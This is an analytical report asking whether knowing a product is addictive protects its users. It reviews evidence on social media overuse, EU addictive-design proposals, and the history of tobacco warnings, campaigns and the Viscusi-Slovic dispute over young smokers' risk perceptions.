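# Does Knowing That a Product Is Addictive Protect Its Users? Evidence from Tobacco, Gambling, Opioids, Social Media and AI Companions

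## What it would mean for awareness to protect users

Many people who use cigarettes, slot machines or social media feeds say they would rather use them less. A woman might tell a colleague over lunch that a video app is addictive and that she means to cut down, then open it that evening to answer a message and still be watching videos at midnight. For decades governments have tried to help people like her with health warnings, labels and, more recently, on-screen reminders. Information costs little to provide and leaves people free to choose, but she already had at least some of it at lunch. What would she have to know, and what would have to happen next, for the knowledge to protect her?

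Her evening is ordinary. In a survey by Ko and colleagues, cited in *Self-Control in Cyberspace* (2019), 64% of smartphone users felt they overused their phones and 60% wanted to change their habits. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026), a study of sessions that people regret, cites Reinecke and Hofmann's finding that more than half of social media sessions conflict with another important goal. *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (2024) reviews earlier research showing that people regret passively viewing a feed more than searching or messaging, and that they regret drifting, as she did, from what they came to do into recommended content.

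### Products that people use more than they want to

In this report, an engineered compulsive product is one whose design makes people use it more than they say, on reflection, they want to. The most important design feature of a cigarette is its nicotine dose, which manufacturers can hold at a level that keeps smokers dependent. A slot machine pays out at unpredictable intervals, so any spin might win. A social media feed with infinite scroll loads new posts as users near the bottom, so they never reach an end where they might have stopped.

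The definition does not require a medical diagnosis. Over 10% of the world's population has problematic internet use, a loss of control that damages health, work or social life, according to a *Lancet Psychiatry* estimate reported in *Major Study Finds That the Internet, With All Its Intentionally Addictive Features* (Wilkins, 2026). Many more people merely use their phones more than they would like. The definition also does not require that the designer intended to encourage compulsive use. The Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission proposed on November 11, 2026, is similar in this respect. It would require services to let users disable features "designed, or reasonably foreseen, to encourage compulsive use", as Stanciuc (2026) put it in *Digital Fairness Act*. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) reports that this proposal and the KIDS Act, proposed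 the same autumn, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

Patrick Grady of the technology think tank ITIF (2026) calls the category made-up. He argues that social media addiction is not a recognized disorder, and that a rule about "compulsive" or "excessive" use might as well cover books and television. He has a point about the word "addiction", but his objection is weaker against a definition based on what users themselves want, which would exclude someone who reads a novel until three in the morning and is glad of it. A harder problem for that definition is that people may say they want less screen time because it sounds respectable.

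Users' responses to being offered a limit are better evidence. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in *Digital addiction*, describe a 2020 experiment in which 89% of people given a tool for capping their own social media use set a cap, with no reward for doing so. They estimate that self-control problems, which habit makes worse, account for 31% of participants' use, or 48 minutes a day. This excess was under ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and over an hour for another 32%, so the same feed can be compulsive for one user and barely so for another. Allcott and his coauthors also concede that nobody yet has a good way to tell addictive features from merely engaging ones.

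### Five things that "awareness" can mean

The phrase "aware of the danger" can describe at least five states of mind, and the woman could be in some of them without being in the others.

Most warnings give people knowledge of harm, such as that smoking causes lung cancer or that scrolling at night reduces sleep. Knowledge of addictiveness is the separate belief that a product is hard to give up after starting. A sixteen-year-old can be quite sure that cigarettes kill and smoke anyway, because he wrongly expects to quit at twenty-five, long before he would get cancer.

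Knowledge of the designer's intent is more about the company than the user. It spread widely in 2026, when a Los Angeles jury held Meta and YouTube liable over apps it judged addictive and harmful to young people, a verdict discussed in Scientific American's *Do you think these social media apps are addictive?* Anger at a company may affect people differently than fear for themselves. In *An experimental study of messages communicating potential harms of electronic cigarettes*, for instance, people rated a message labeled "Big tobacco" as less effective than one about formaldehyde.

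Awareness can also mean insight into one's own use, which is a fair idea of how much one uses the product and whether that use is out of control. A person can hold every general belief above and still think it describes only other people. The woman at lunch has part of this insight. She knows she uses the product too much, but she may guess one hour a day when her phone has logged two.

Having the danger in mind at the moment of use is probably the most demanding of the five, since she has to remember at eleven at night what she said at lunch. The product can make this harder. The European Commission (2026), in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, argued that a constant supply of new content fuels the urge to scroll and shifts the brain into "autopilot mode", though its investigation was still open. Chiossi, Haliburton and colleagues (2023), in *Short-Form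 Videos Degrade Our Capacity to Retain Intentions*, offer some experimental support for the general idea. They had 60 people try to remember a planned action across an interruption. Time on TikTok made people significantly worse at this, while time on Twitter, on YouTube or doing nothing had no similar effect. Stopping at half past ten is also a planned action that someone has to remember while scrolling, but the task did not involve warnings and the sample was small, so the result is only a hint.

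### The case for awareness, in five steps

The argument that awareness protects people is intuitive. Nobody wants a product to take more of their time, money or health than they would willingly give, so people who learn that it does will use it less. For that to come true, five things have to hold:

1. The user receives the message and believes it.
2. She applies it to herself.
3. She forms an intention to change.
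4. She carries out the intention when the urge comes.
5. The maker does not change the product in ways that cancel the effect.

Each of these is a factual claim, and each could turn out false.

UNC School of Medicine's *Information Processing Paradigm* divides the handling of a persuasive message into attention, comprehension and acceptance. The claim that warnings produce belief fails if people who see a warning cannot recall it afterwards, misunderstand it, or recall it but think it untrue. If nearly everyone believed the message beforehand, high rates of belief afterwards cannot be credited to the warning. A label reading "this app may be addictive", for example, would tell the woman nothing she had not already said herself.

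Users are not applying what they know to themselves if smokers rate the danger as high for smokers in general but low for themselves, or if heavy users feel no more at risk than light users.

The claim about intention is false if people accept that they are at risk but don't plan to change. If they plan to use more, awareness has backfired. Psychologists call this reactance, a resistance to messages that people feel threaten their freedom. The form of the intention probably also matters. *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* distinguishes goal intentions, such as getting fit, from behavioral intentions, such as exercising five times a week. Someone who intends to leave their phone in the kitchen after ten can tell whether they have kept to it much more easily than someone who intends to use it less.

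The test of carrying out the intention is whether people who sincerely meant to cut down end up using less than similar people who never meant to. *Before You Scroll Again* treats self-control as the result of weighing, in the moment, the expected reward, the effort and what one gives up by not doing something else. On that account, a fact a user learned last month helps only if it influences how she weighs these things tonight. It may not, because people give extra weight to what happens now (present bias) and can keep wanting something after they stop liking it.

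People often fail to act on their intentions even when no company is working against them. Roughly half of the people who intend to adopt a health behavior do not follow through, according to the meta-analyses in *Feeling connected but dissimilar to one's future self reduces the intention-behavior gap*. Some of those behaviors, such as attending a cancer screening, take a single appointment, whereas the woman has to follow through on her intention every night. This is one argument for the off switch in the EU proposal, which would replace a nightly refusal with a single decision. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the switch still leaves people to protect themselves against features such as autoplay and engagement streaks. The Commission considered having such features off by default for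 everyone but rejected the idea, partly out of concern for business models.

The condition about the maker is easy to forget because it doesn't concern the user's psychology. It fails if use drops after a warning and then rises again after a redesign, with no change in users' beliefs or intentions. Tobacco companies responded to health fears with filters and "light" cigarettes, and an app company can adjust its recommendations in an afternoon.

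Awareness might also protect people without most of these steps. Voters and jurors who know how a product works may support taxes, bans or damages, which would protect even users who never read a warning. That benefit is real, but it comes from regulation and should not be attributed to a warning label that changes nobody's own use.

### What the steps multiply to

Some invented numbers show why the chain matters. Suppose 80% of users believe a message, half of those apply it to themselves, half of those intend to cut down, and a quarter of those succeed. Then

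0.80 × 0.50 × 0.50 × 0.25 = 0.05

and 5% of users change. None of these figures comes from a study.

Even so, the arithmetic shows why it matters which step is weakest. A message that convinced every user would raise the result only to 6.25%, because belief was already near its maximum. Raising the share of intenders who succeed from a quarter to half would double the result to 10%. For products whose dangers everybody knows, the weakest step is unlikely to be belief.

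Helping 5% of users is still worthwhile, because a label costs little and 5% of 100 million users is five million people. But if those 5% were average users who cut their use in half, total use would fall by only 2.5%, and a redesign that raised everyone else's use by 3% would more than offset that.

### Outcomes, and who changes

Researchers usually measure only one or two of the steps from awareness to lasting change, which are noticing a message, believing it, intending to change, attempting to change, and changing for good. A result for an early step is weak evidence of lasting change. The woman noticed, believed, intended and arguably attempted, all within a day, and a survey at lunchtime would have counted her as a success. One vaccination study, *Factors Affecting Intention to Receive and Self-Reported Receipt of 2009 Pandemic (H1N1)*, cites a review of 47 experiments in which medium-to-large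 changes in intention brought only small-to-medium changes in behavior.

The timing of an evaluation matters for the same reason. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, cited in *Developing the Message Assessment Scale for Tobacco Prevention Campaigns*, advises that a well-funded media campaign can be expected to change attitudes after 12 to 18 months on air and behavior after 18 to 24 months. An evaluation at six months could miss a later effect, or it could count a burst of quit attempts, most of which will have failed by the following year.

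Whether awareness keeps people from starting and whether it helps them stop are also separate questions. A teenager who has never smoked has no craving to overcome, so a warning only has to sway a decision he may make once or twice. Someone who has smoked for twenty years has to resist a dependence many times a day. The same warning could easily work on the teenager and do nothing for the smoker. The reverse is also possible, since lung disease is a more distant threat at sixteen than at fifty. A country's smoking rate can fall for years because fewer teenagers start, even if smokers quit no more often than before. Most adults already have social media accounts and few want to give them up entirely, so the outcome of interest there is usually cutting down.

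### What each kind of study can show

Much of the research on warnings uses perceived-effectiveness ratings, in which people judge how much a message would discourage them. *Tailored Cigarette Warning Messages* describes a widely used scale on which people rate, from one to five, their agreement with three statements: that the message discourages them from wanting to smoke, makes them concerned about the health effects of smoking, and makes smoking seem unpleasant to them. Such ratings are quick to collect and help health agencies choose between drafts. *Perceived effectiveness of text-based tobacco control messages among Chinese young people* reports that when 147 young people in China ranked tobacco messages, 29.9% chose one about cancers as the most effective and 7.5% chose one about addiction. But a ranking does not measure whether anyone smoked less, and the raters are predicting their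 own behavior, which people can get wrong.

A randomized trial gives better evidence. Researchers assign people by chance to receive a warning or not, so the groups are otherwise alike and any later difference in use beyond what chance would produce is due to the warning. Allcott and colleagues used this design to test their limit-setting tool with roughly 2,000 American adults. A trial can measure outcomes at any point on the ladder, and one that logs actual minutes or cigarettes is more useful than one that asks about plans. But trials tend to be short, and volunteers know they are being studied. Companies also don't redesign an app because a few thousand people saw a warning, so a trial can test everything up to the moment of temptation but provides little evidence about how the maker would respond.

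Before-and-after population data include the effects of that response. If a country puts warnings on cigarette packs and smoking falls over the next five years, the figures reflect the behavior of real smokers over a realistic period, with the industry free to react. They also reflect the tax rise that year, the ban on smoking in bars, and any decline already under way. A neighboring country without the new warnings makes a useful comparison if its taxes and bar rules did not change as well.

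## Knowing that a product harms health: the tobacco record

Cigarettes have supplied more before-and-after data than any other product engineered to be compulsive. Americans learned of the danger in several bursts, starting in the early 1950s, and economists can use tax records to see how many cigarettes people bought after each one. Consumption peaked at about 4,200 cigarettes per adult in 1963 and had dropped to about 2,000 by the early 2000s, according to BMSG (2004), a memo from the Berkeley Media Studies Group. If knowing that a product is harmful protects the users of any such product, it should have protected smokers, though much else changed over those forty years.

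### What happened after each scare

Newspapers and magazines first widely reported a link between smoking and lung cancer in 1953 and 1954. Consumption per adult fell in both years, then recovered. *The historical decline of tobacco smoking among United States physicians* (Smith, 2008) puts the 1954 drop at 6%.

On January 11, 1964, Surgeon General Luther Terry released a 404-page report in which a committee of experts named cigarette smoking as a cause of lung cancer. That February manufacturers shipped 29.2 billion cigarettes to retailers, 23% fewer than a year earlier, according to U.S. News & World Report's *Smoking Scare?* (1965). Sales of cigars and pipe tobacco jumped. In March cigarette shipments were only about 4% lower than a year earlier, and the total for 1964 was 3% below the record set in 1963. Shipments probably exaggerate the fall in smoking, since shopkeepers who expect a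 slump order less. The operator of a chain of tobacco shops in Chicago told the magazine that his cigarette sales fell 10% in the week after the report and were back to normal four weeks later. In Britain, sales had similarly dropped sharply in 1962, when the Royal College of Physicians issued its own report, and reached a new record the following year.

Economists later tried to measure these shocks more carefully. *Changes in the Smoking-and-Health Environment*, a chapter of the Surgeon General's 1989 report, reviews more than a dozen statistical studies. In most of them, the estimated fall in consumption per adult was between 3% and 8% in the year of the event. Many of the researchers thought consumption then quickly returned to its earlier level, but Ippolito, Murphy and Sant concluded that some of the scares had lowered demand permanently.

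A return to the old level is less of a failure if smoking would otherwise have kept growing. BMSG estimates that American adults would have smoked 20 to 30% more in 1975 if the trend from before 1964 had continued. That estimate depends on how long the growth would have lasted, which nobody can observe, but women's smoking gives some reason to believe it. Smoking among women had climbed rapidly since the Second World War, as it had among men two or three decades earlier, but it stopped climbing in the mid-1960s at a level far below the men's peak.

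Antismoking messages on television then came closer to a sustained campaign. Between 1967 and 1970, stations that ran cigarette commercials had to give airtime to these messages under the Fairness Doctrine, a federal rule requiring balance on controversial subjects. Consumption per adult fell in every year that the messages ran. Most analysts attribute some of the decline to the messages, with estimates of their effect ranging from very little to 14% of consumption, although Ippolito and colleagues found no separate effect. The economist Hamilton calculated that the messages cut annual consumption by 531 cigarettes per adult, while the industry's commercials raised it by only 95. Saffer (1996), in *Studying the Effects of Alcohol Advertising on Consumption*, suggests that the difference might arise because each additional advertisement has less effect than the one before, and viewers had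 seen far more cigarette commercials than antismoking messages.

The effect on teenagers seems to have faded quickly. Lewit, Coate and Grossman, using data on more than 6,700 young people, found that the messages reduced teenage smoking by 5.2% in their first year and by less in the second, as the novelty wore off. In 1971 Congress took cigarette commercials off television and radio, and stations no longer had to donate airtime to anti-smoking messages. Hamilton concluded that the ban had therefore increased smoking. Other researchers have looked for that increase and found no sign of it.

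### Smokers who switched

Worried smokers could switch to a different kind of cigarette instead of quitting. Filter cigarettes grew from 1% of the American market in 1952 to 38% in 1957, while manufacturers advertised filters as a way to remove whatever was harmful in smoke. Cigarettes low in tar and nicotine later grew from 4% of the market in 1970 to 56% in 1981, helped by half of the industry's advertising budget. Schneider, Klein and Murphy, whose work the 1989 chapter discusses, thought switching was the public's main response to the health evidence.

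These smokers had taken in the message, applied it to themselves and acted on it, so they had completed the early steps from awareness to protection. But they switched to low-nicotine cigarettes, and people who smoke these tend to compensate for the smaller dose, for instance by smoking more. Surveys in the 1970s also found that many smokers believed some brands carried little or no risk. Some smokers would presumably have quit if the industry had not offered them an alternative that felt safe. In 1989 the net effect of switching on health was still unknown.

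The warning label also benefited the companies. *Compromise or Capitulation?*, a history of tobacco regulation, describes the 1965 law as a bargain in which Congress required a warning on every American pack but barred states and cities from controlling cigarette advertising on their own. The label gave manufacturers a defense when sick smokers sued, since a plaintiff who had bought packs with the warning for years could hardly claim ignorance.

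### Doctors

If people keep smoking because they lack information, doctors should have quit early, and American doctors did. Smith reviewed 57 studies and found that the share of doctors who smoked fell from around 40% in the 1960s to under 10% by the 1980s. The surveys differed in which doctors they asked and whether they counted pipes, and one from 1982 still found that 15% of male physicians and 21% of female physicians smoked cigarettes. Part of the decline reflects younger doctors who had never smoked, but many older doctors quit. In a study that followed the same 45 physicians between 1949 and 1967, the share who smoked dropped from 64% to 30%. In Britain, according to U.S. News & World Report, a third of the doctors who habitually smoked cigarettes quit within about ten years, at a time when three out of four British men still smoked.

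Smoking among doctors, the best-informed group in the country, took about two decades to fall from 40% to 10%. This suggests that awareness can help, but slowly. Over the same period, doctors' expectations of each other also changed. By 1971 physicians were reading advice to "heal thyself", and their profession increasingly regarded a smoking doctor as a bad example to patients. Home life may also have played a part, since a New York study from 1968 found that doctors who had never smoked tended to have wives who had never smoked.

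Comparing doctors across countries helps separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of norms. Dutch and Japanese doctors had access to the same research as American doctors, yet 55% of Dutch doctors smoked in 1981 and 42% of Japanese doctors in 1983. Differences in knowledge about lung cancer probably don't explain why they smoked more than American doctors. A survey of American lung specialists, who must have known the facts about lung cancer better than anyone, found that between 5% and 19% of them smoked. Knowledge seems to have reduced doctors' smoking most where their colleagues also acted on it.

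### Information, taxes and laws

American smokers of the 1960s and 1970s also faced rising taxes, the end of television commercials and, later, no-smoking rules at work. The health economist Kenneth Warner made the most thorough attempt to separate these influences, and the 1989 chapter sets out his results. He used a statistical model of consumption per adult from 1947 to 1987 that included prices, the years of prominent antismoking activity and the previous year's consumption, which stands in for addiction. He then removed the estimated effect of the antismoking activity, including its carryover from year to year, to calculate how much people would have smoked without it.

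Warner estimated that, at actual prices, consumption in 1987 would have been 79% higher without the antismoking activity. The estimate rose to 89% when he assumed that the real price of cigarettes would have stayed constant after 1963, on the theory that legislators had raised taxes because of the health evidence. By these estimates, price changes explain only a small part of the gap between actual consumption and what it would have been without the activity.

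The 79% that Warner called a "pure" publicity effect covers nearly everything other than price that grew out of concern about smoking, including the advertising ban, restrictions on smoking in public places and the growing sense that smoking indoors was rude. The figure is best read as an upper limit on the effect of information alone, and only if smoking would otherwise have continued to rise.

Estimates for the individual laws are rougher. Leung, Leung and colleagues (2009), in *Fighting Tobacco Smoking*, cite findings that smoke-free workplaces lower the share of workers who smoke by about 4 percentage points and cut workers' total consumption by 29%. State-level data from the United States are harder to interpret, because such laws pass more easily where fewer people smoke. Chaloupka and Saffer concluded that this probably explained the correlation they saw. Saffer also reviews a study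 of advertising bans in 22 countries by Laugesen and Meads. It found no effect before 1973, when companies could shift their money to sponsorship and store displays, but a clear reduction once countries adopted broader restrictions. Cessation aids matter less for this period, since Americans needed a prescription for nicotine gum and patches until 1996.

Further evidence suggests that information had an effect of its own. Doctors paid the same tobacco taxes and saw the same commercials as their patients. Taxes also burden poorer people most, yet BMSG notes that many highly educated people were among the smokers who quit after 1964. Higher prices would not produce that pattern, but news that reached people mostly through print might.

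For later decades, the effect of health information becomes almost impossible to separate from the effects of other measures. Leung and colleagues point out that most governments that succeeded in reducing smoking introduced several measures at once. Health information also led to some of the laws, so a smoker who quits because her office went smoke-free may be quitting indirectly because of what other people knew about the harms.

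### Never starting and quitting

Warner, working partly with Murt, also estimated how many people in each generation would have smoked without the antismoking campaign. The table gives some of the 1989 chapter's results for 1985.

| Born | Men smoking in 1985 | Men, estimate without campaign | Women smoking in 1985 | Women, estimate without campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1911–20 | 22% | 45% | 18% | 31% |
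| 1931–40 | 35% | 54% | 32% | 49% |
| 1951–60 | 38% | 66% | 32% | 54% |

The gap is widest in the youngest group, as one would expect if refusing a first cigarette is easier than quitting. Men born in the 1950s were children or in their early teens when the 1964 report came out. Smoking among them peaked at 42%, compared with 70% among men born in the 1920s, so most of the gap for the younger men must come from people who never started smoking or quit very early.

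The oldest men in the table show that quitting mattered too. They were between 43 and 53 in 1964, past the age at which people start smoking, and 60% of them smoked the following year. By 1985 only 22% did. Warner estimated that deaths and ordinary quitting would have lowered the figure to 45%, which leaves 23 points for smokers who quit because of the campaign, in his broad sense of the term. Altogether, he estimated that 56 million Americans smoked in 1985, instead of the 91 million who would have without the campaign. These estimates depend on many assumptions about how each generation would have behaved without it, and the chapter recommends treating them as a qualitative demonstration.

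Warnings about smoking did not protect everyone equally, and the medium may have mattered as much as the facts. According to the research that Leung and colleagues review, the health scares of the 1950s, which people mostly read about, had relatively little influence on smoking in poorer groups. Those groups responded much more to the televised messages of 1967 to 1970, and smokers of all social classes responded about equally to a television campaign in Sydney in 1983.

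### Pictures on the pack

A warning on a cigarette pack reaches every smoker each time they take out a cigarette. For its first two decades, the American warning was a single sentence in small print on the side of the pack. It first read "Caution: Cigarette smoking may be hazardous to your health", and from 1970 a firmer version described smoking as dangerous. *Young Adults’ Perceptions of Cigarette Warning Labels* recounts that the Federal Trade Commission judged the warning overexposed, outdated and abstract in 1981. Congress replaced it with four rotating text warnings in 1984 and ordered pictures as well in 2009. Tobacco companies sued, and in 2012 a federal appeals court ruled against the government's chosen images, saying the Food and Drug Administration had "not provided a shred of evidence" that such pictures reduce smoking.

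The court's criticism of the research of the time was harsh but partly right. *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings* (Noar, Hall and colleagues, 2015) combined 37 experiments covering 33,613 participants. Pictures did better than text on 12 of 17 outcomes, including holding attention and strengthening the intention to quit. But almost none of the experiments measured whether people smoked less.

In *Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior*, Brewer, Hall and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 2,149 adult smokers in California and North Carolina to receive pictorial or text warnings on their cigarette packs. Participants brought about eight days' worth of their own cigarettes to each weekly visit, and staff put either a pictorial warning on the top half of the front and back of each pack or a text warning on the side. The pictures increased both attempts to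 quit and short-term quitting. After four weeks, 40% of the picture group had tried to quit for at least a day, compared with 34% of the text group. At the final visit, 5.7% of the picture group had not smoked for a week, compared with 3.8% of the text group.

These effects are modest, and the evidence has limits. Smokers reported their own behavior, with no nicotine tests to confirm it, and going a week without cigarettes is much easier than quitting for good. The pictorial labels were also larger and more prominent than the text ones, so the trial could not isolate the effect of the pictures. Still, the effect was no smaller among poorer or less educated smokers, who made up a large part of the sample, and two in a hundred is a good return for a measure that costs governments almost nothing to keep in place.

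More surprisingly, the pictures did not change how likely participants thought smoking was to harm them. On a scale from one to five, both groups averaged 3.4 at the end. *Understanding Why Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings Increase Quit Attempts* (Brewer, Parada and colleagues, 2019) examined the same trial and found that the pictures had drawn attention, upset people, started conversations and kept the harms of smoking on their minds. These reactions accounted for the extra quit attempts, and changes in perceived risk explained none of the effect. A later meta-analysis of 57 studies in 13 countries also found that pictorial warnings affected feelings but not beliefs about risk, as UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Pictures on cigarette warning labels can help smokers kick the habit* (2020) reports. One likely reason beliefs did not change is that smokers' belief in the danger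 was already high.

Dutch smokers show a similar pattern outside the laboratory. *How the New European Union's (Pictorial) Tobacco Health Warnings Influence Quit Attempts* (van Mourik, Candel and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 1,017 smokers in late 2016, some months after the EU introduced new pictorial warnings, and again a year later. Those who noticed the warnings more were more worried, knew more about the risks, viewed quitting more favorably and were more aware of social pressure to quit. Worry, attitude and social pressure were associated with later attempts to quit, but knowledge wasn't. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show that the warnings caused any of this.

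If this account is right, a pack warning mainly affects the last of the five kinds of awareness, having the danger in mind at the moment of use. A pack-a-day smoker sees the pack about 600 times a month, always with a cigarette within reach, while the woman using the video app at eleven at night had no comparable warning.

### A trial that found no effect on smoking

In *Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Packs on US Smokers’ Cognitions* (2021), Strong, Pierce and colleagues recruited daily smokers in San Diego who were not ready to quit and had 357 of them buy their cigarettes from a study website for three months. One group received ordinary American packs, another received blank packs in an unappealing olive, and the third received packs with Australian warning pictures, such as a gangrenous foot. People with the pictures thought more often about quitting than those with ordinary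 packs and enjoyed their cigarettes somewhat less. But all three groups cut down by about the same amount, roughly two cigarettes a day, and saliva tests for cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine, also showed no difference between them. At the end, 5.5% of the picture group had gone thirty days without smoking, compared with 4.7% of those with ordinary packs.

This trial is too small to refute the earlier one. The confidence interval for the odds of quitting runs from about a third of the ordinary-pack group's odds to nearly four times those odds, so an effect of the size that Brewer and colleagues found remains possible. Many participants also bought a good share of their cigarettes elsewhere. The result for cigarettes per day is more informative, since it makes a large reduction unlikely. The two trials had such different volunteers that they don't support even a best guess about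 the overall effect, but their results are compatible with pictures prompting some smokers to make an attempt they were already considering, while having little effect on those who weren't ready to quit.

Other trials have had mixed results. In *Effects of cigarette package colors and warning labels*, 184 daily Marlboro smokers, whose beliefs about the risks were already mostly correct, received packs with either graphic or text warnings. The type of warning made no difference to how much they smoked. In *Waterpipe-specific pictorial health warning labels are effective in reducing subjective measures*, Shaukat, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) had 100 young waterpipe smokers in Florida smoke for 45 minutes with pictorial warnings on the device and for 45 minutes without, and found lower exposure to toxicants with the warnings. That is a measured change in the body, but a single session with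 the warnings cannot show whether the effect would last after smokers had seen them for a month.

### A national campaign

Mass-media campaigns can have room for longer stories than labels do. Tips From Former Smokers, the first national antismoking campaign funded by the US government, put former smokers with serious illnesses on television in 2012. Brewer and colleagues cite an evaluation by McAfee and others, which found that the campaign raised the share of smokers who tried to quit by 3.7 percentage points. Nationwide, that came to an estimated 1.64 million attempts and 220,000 people who quit.

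On these figures, about 13% of the attempts to quit succeeded, so most of the people who tried to quit because of the campaign were soon smoking again. But the three months of advertising cost $54 million, or roughly $245 for each person who quit, which is far less than the cost of treating lung cancer. The estimate is less certain than one from a randomized trial, because the campaign was national and there was no randomly chosen group of smokers who didn't see it.

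### Wear-out

Pack warnings remain after a campaign's funding runs out, but they become familiar. *The effectiveness of graphic health warnings on tobacco products* (Pang, Saleme and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 35 studies that followed people over time and found that warnings became less effective whatever their format. Hitchman and others found that Canada's picture warnings lost more of their effect over the years than American text warnings did, but the pictures were much more effective to begin with and remained more effective throughout.

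Changing the warnings helps smokers learn. Australian smokers became more likely to know that smoking causes blindness after a warning about it appeared on packs, and in Canada awareness of some facts declined once they were no longer on the label. It is less certain whether new pictures also restore the warnings' emotional effect. Li and others followed smokers in Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom and found that two sets of warnings used in rotation wore out no more slowly than a single set. They suspected that the size of the warnings mattered more. Most of these studies tracked whether smokers noticed the warnings, thought about them or gave up a cigarette because of them, so they don't show how much of the extra quitting that Brewer and colleagues saw in the first four weeks would remain after four years.

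## Knowing that a product is addictive, or was designed to be

A new smoker can know that cigarettes kill without knowing how hard it will be to stop. The economist W. Kip Viscusi and the psychologist Paul Slovic argued for years over how many teenagers start smoking because they wrongly expect to quit in time, and whether their decision can be called informed.

### Viscusi and Slovic

Viscusi used a national telephone survey that asked more than 3,000 people aged 16 or older how many of 100 cigarette smokers would get lung cancer because they smoke. The average answer was about 43, while scientific estimates at the time ranged from 5 to 10. People aged 16 to 21 overestimated the risk even more than older people did, and those who thought the risk was higher were less likely to smoke. Viscusi concluded that people weigh the dangers of smoking against its pleasures much as they weigh the costs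 and benefits of other products, and that campaigns to make young people more aware of the danger have little point.

Slovic (1998), in *Do Adolescent Smokers Know the Risks?*, noted that these conclusions seemed to support the cigarette companies' usual defense against lawsuits from sick smokers. Viscusi later testified for the companies in a federal lawsuit, but his argument has to be judged on the survey data, and Slovic had several objections to his use of it. One was that a teenager can give a high number for lung cancer without knowing what the disease is like to live with. Another was that the question was about 100 other people, and people tend to think they are at lower risk than others in the same position.

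Whether smokers overestimate their risk of disease also depends on how the risk is measured. Someone who guesses that 40 in 100 smokers and 20 in 100 nonsmokers will get lung cancer has overestimated both risks, but also believes that smoking only doubles the risk, when it actually multiplies it many times over. Krosnick, Malhotra and colleagues (2017), in *Perceptions of health risks of cigarette smoking*, found that most Americans underestimate this ratio, and that their estimates of it predict who starts and who quits better than the kind of number Viscusi collected.

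Slovic also suspected that young smokers thought the first few years of smoking carried no risk. He surveyed students at a high school in a small coastal town in Oregon. Nearly all of them, smokers included, agreed that smoking a pack a day would eventually harm a person's health. But about a third of the 50 students who smoked six or more cigarettes a day also agreed that there is "really no risk at all" for the first few years, and about 40% thought the next cigarette would probably do no harm. Nonsmokers were much less likely to agree with either statement. The sample was small and local, but in a 1989 national survey, 21% of smokers aged 12 to 18 likewise believed it was safe to smoke for only a year or two, compared with 3% of those who had never smoked.

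Believing that the early years are safe does little harm to smokers who quit after a year or two, so Slovic's case depends heavily on whether young smokers can predict when they will quit.

### Did young smokers expect to quit?

The best evidence comes from Monitoring the Future, a University of Michigan study that asked high school seniors whether they would be smoking in five years and contacted them again five to six years later. Slovic reported that 85% had predicted they probably or definitely would not be smoking. But of those who had smoked one to five cigarettes a day as seniors, only about a third had quit, and nearly half were smoking more.

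Viscusi replied in his testimony in the federal case, Philip Morris USA's *Defendants' Written Direct Examination of W. Kip Viscusi*. He pointed out that the 85% who expected to be nonsmokers were seniors who smoked less than one cigarette a day, whereas the disappointing quit rates were among heavier smokers. He also argued that only people who say "definitely" have made a prediction, and by that count more people quit than had said they would.

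| Smoking as a high school senior | Said they definitely would not be smoking in five years | Had quit five to six years later |
|---|---|---|
| Less than one cigarette a day | 28% | 57.8% |
| One to five a day | 16.5% | 29.6% |
| About half a pack a day | 11.3% | 18.8% |
| A pack or more a day | 5.2% | 13.2% |

Viscusi was right that Slovic had compared two different groups, but his own method is also flawed because it treats students who said they would "probably" not be smoking as having no expectation. A fairer test keeps each group separate and counts the "probably" answers too. Among the lightest smokers, 85% expected to be nonsmokers, so at most 15% expected to still be smoking, but 42% were. Among those who smoked a pack or more a day, 32% expected to have stopped, and 13% had.

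By this count, both groups were too optimistic, but in different ways. Two thirds of the pack-a-day seniors did not expect to quit, which suggests that they had already learned something about addiction from smoking heavily. The occasional smokers' forecasts were worse for prevention, because these students were at the stage when stopping is easiest and most of them assumed they would end up stopping. More than half of them were right, so the assumption was reasonable for an individual, but a large minority were wrong.

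Viscusi also cited figures on what teenagers believe about addiction in general. In a survey that Slovic himself helped design, 96% of smokers agreed that the longer you smoke, the harder it is to quit. Over half of those aged 15 to 19 thought that a teenager smoking half a pack a day would show signs of addiction within days or weeks. Only 1% thought quitting would be easy for someone who had smoked for several years, while 23% called it almost impossible and 41% said most people cannot do it. These answers strongly suggest that teenagers have heard that cigarettes are addictive.

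He also disputed the claim that smokers exempt themselves from the risk. In another survey, smokers compared their own chance of getting sick with the average smoker's. Most said it was about the same, and the rest split fairly evenly between higher and lower. Many of those who said "lower" did smoke less than average. Slovic had answered an earlier version of these arguments in *The perils of Viscusi's analyses of smoking risk perceptions* (2000), where he said Viscusi had never shown that smokers understand how hard addiction makes it to quit once they want to.

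These findings are more compatible than the two men allowed. Teenagers can know that smoking is addictive, and even that it is as dangerous for them as for other smokers, yet be wrong about whether they will still be smoking at 23. A warning can give them the first two beliefs, which are about cigarettes. Their prediction depends on how they see their own future, and being told that cigarettes are addictive may not change it if they think they will stop before they become addicted.

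Slovic offered regret as further evidence. Of 58 University of Oregon students who smoked daily, 55% said they would not start again if they could go back, as did 65% of those who had smoked for five years or more. Far larger surveys also found widespread regret. *The near-universal experience of regret among smokers in four countries* (2004) covered more than 8,000 adults in Canada, the United States, Britain and Australia. Viscusi objected that people cannot reconstruct what they knew years ago, and that smokers who have just answered questions about the dangers of smoking will naturally say they regret it. His objection has some force, and people can also regret a gamble that they understood when they took it. So although regret is good evidence that smokers now wish they didn't smoke, it is a poor guide to what they believed when they started.

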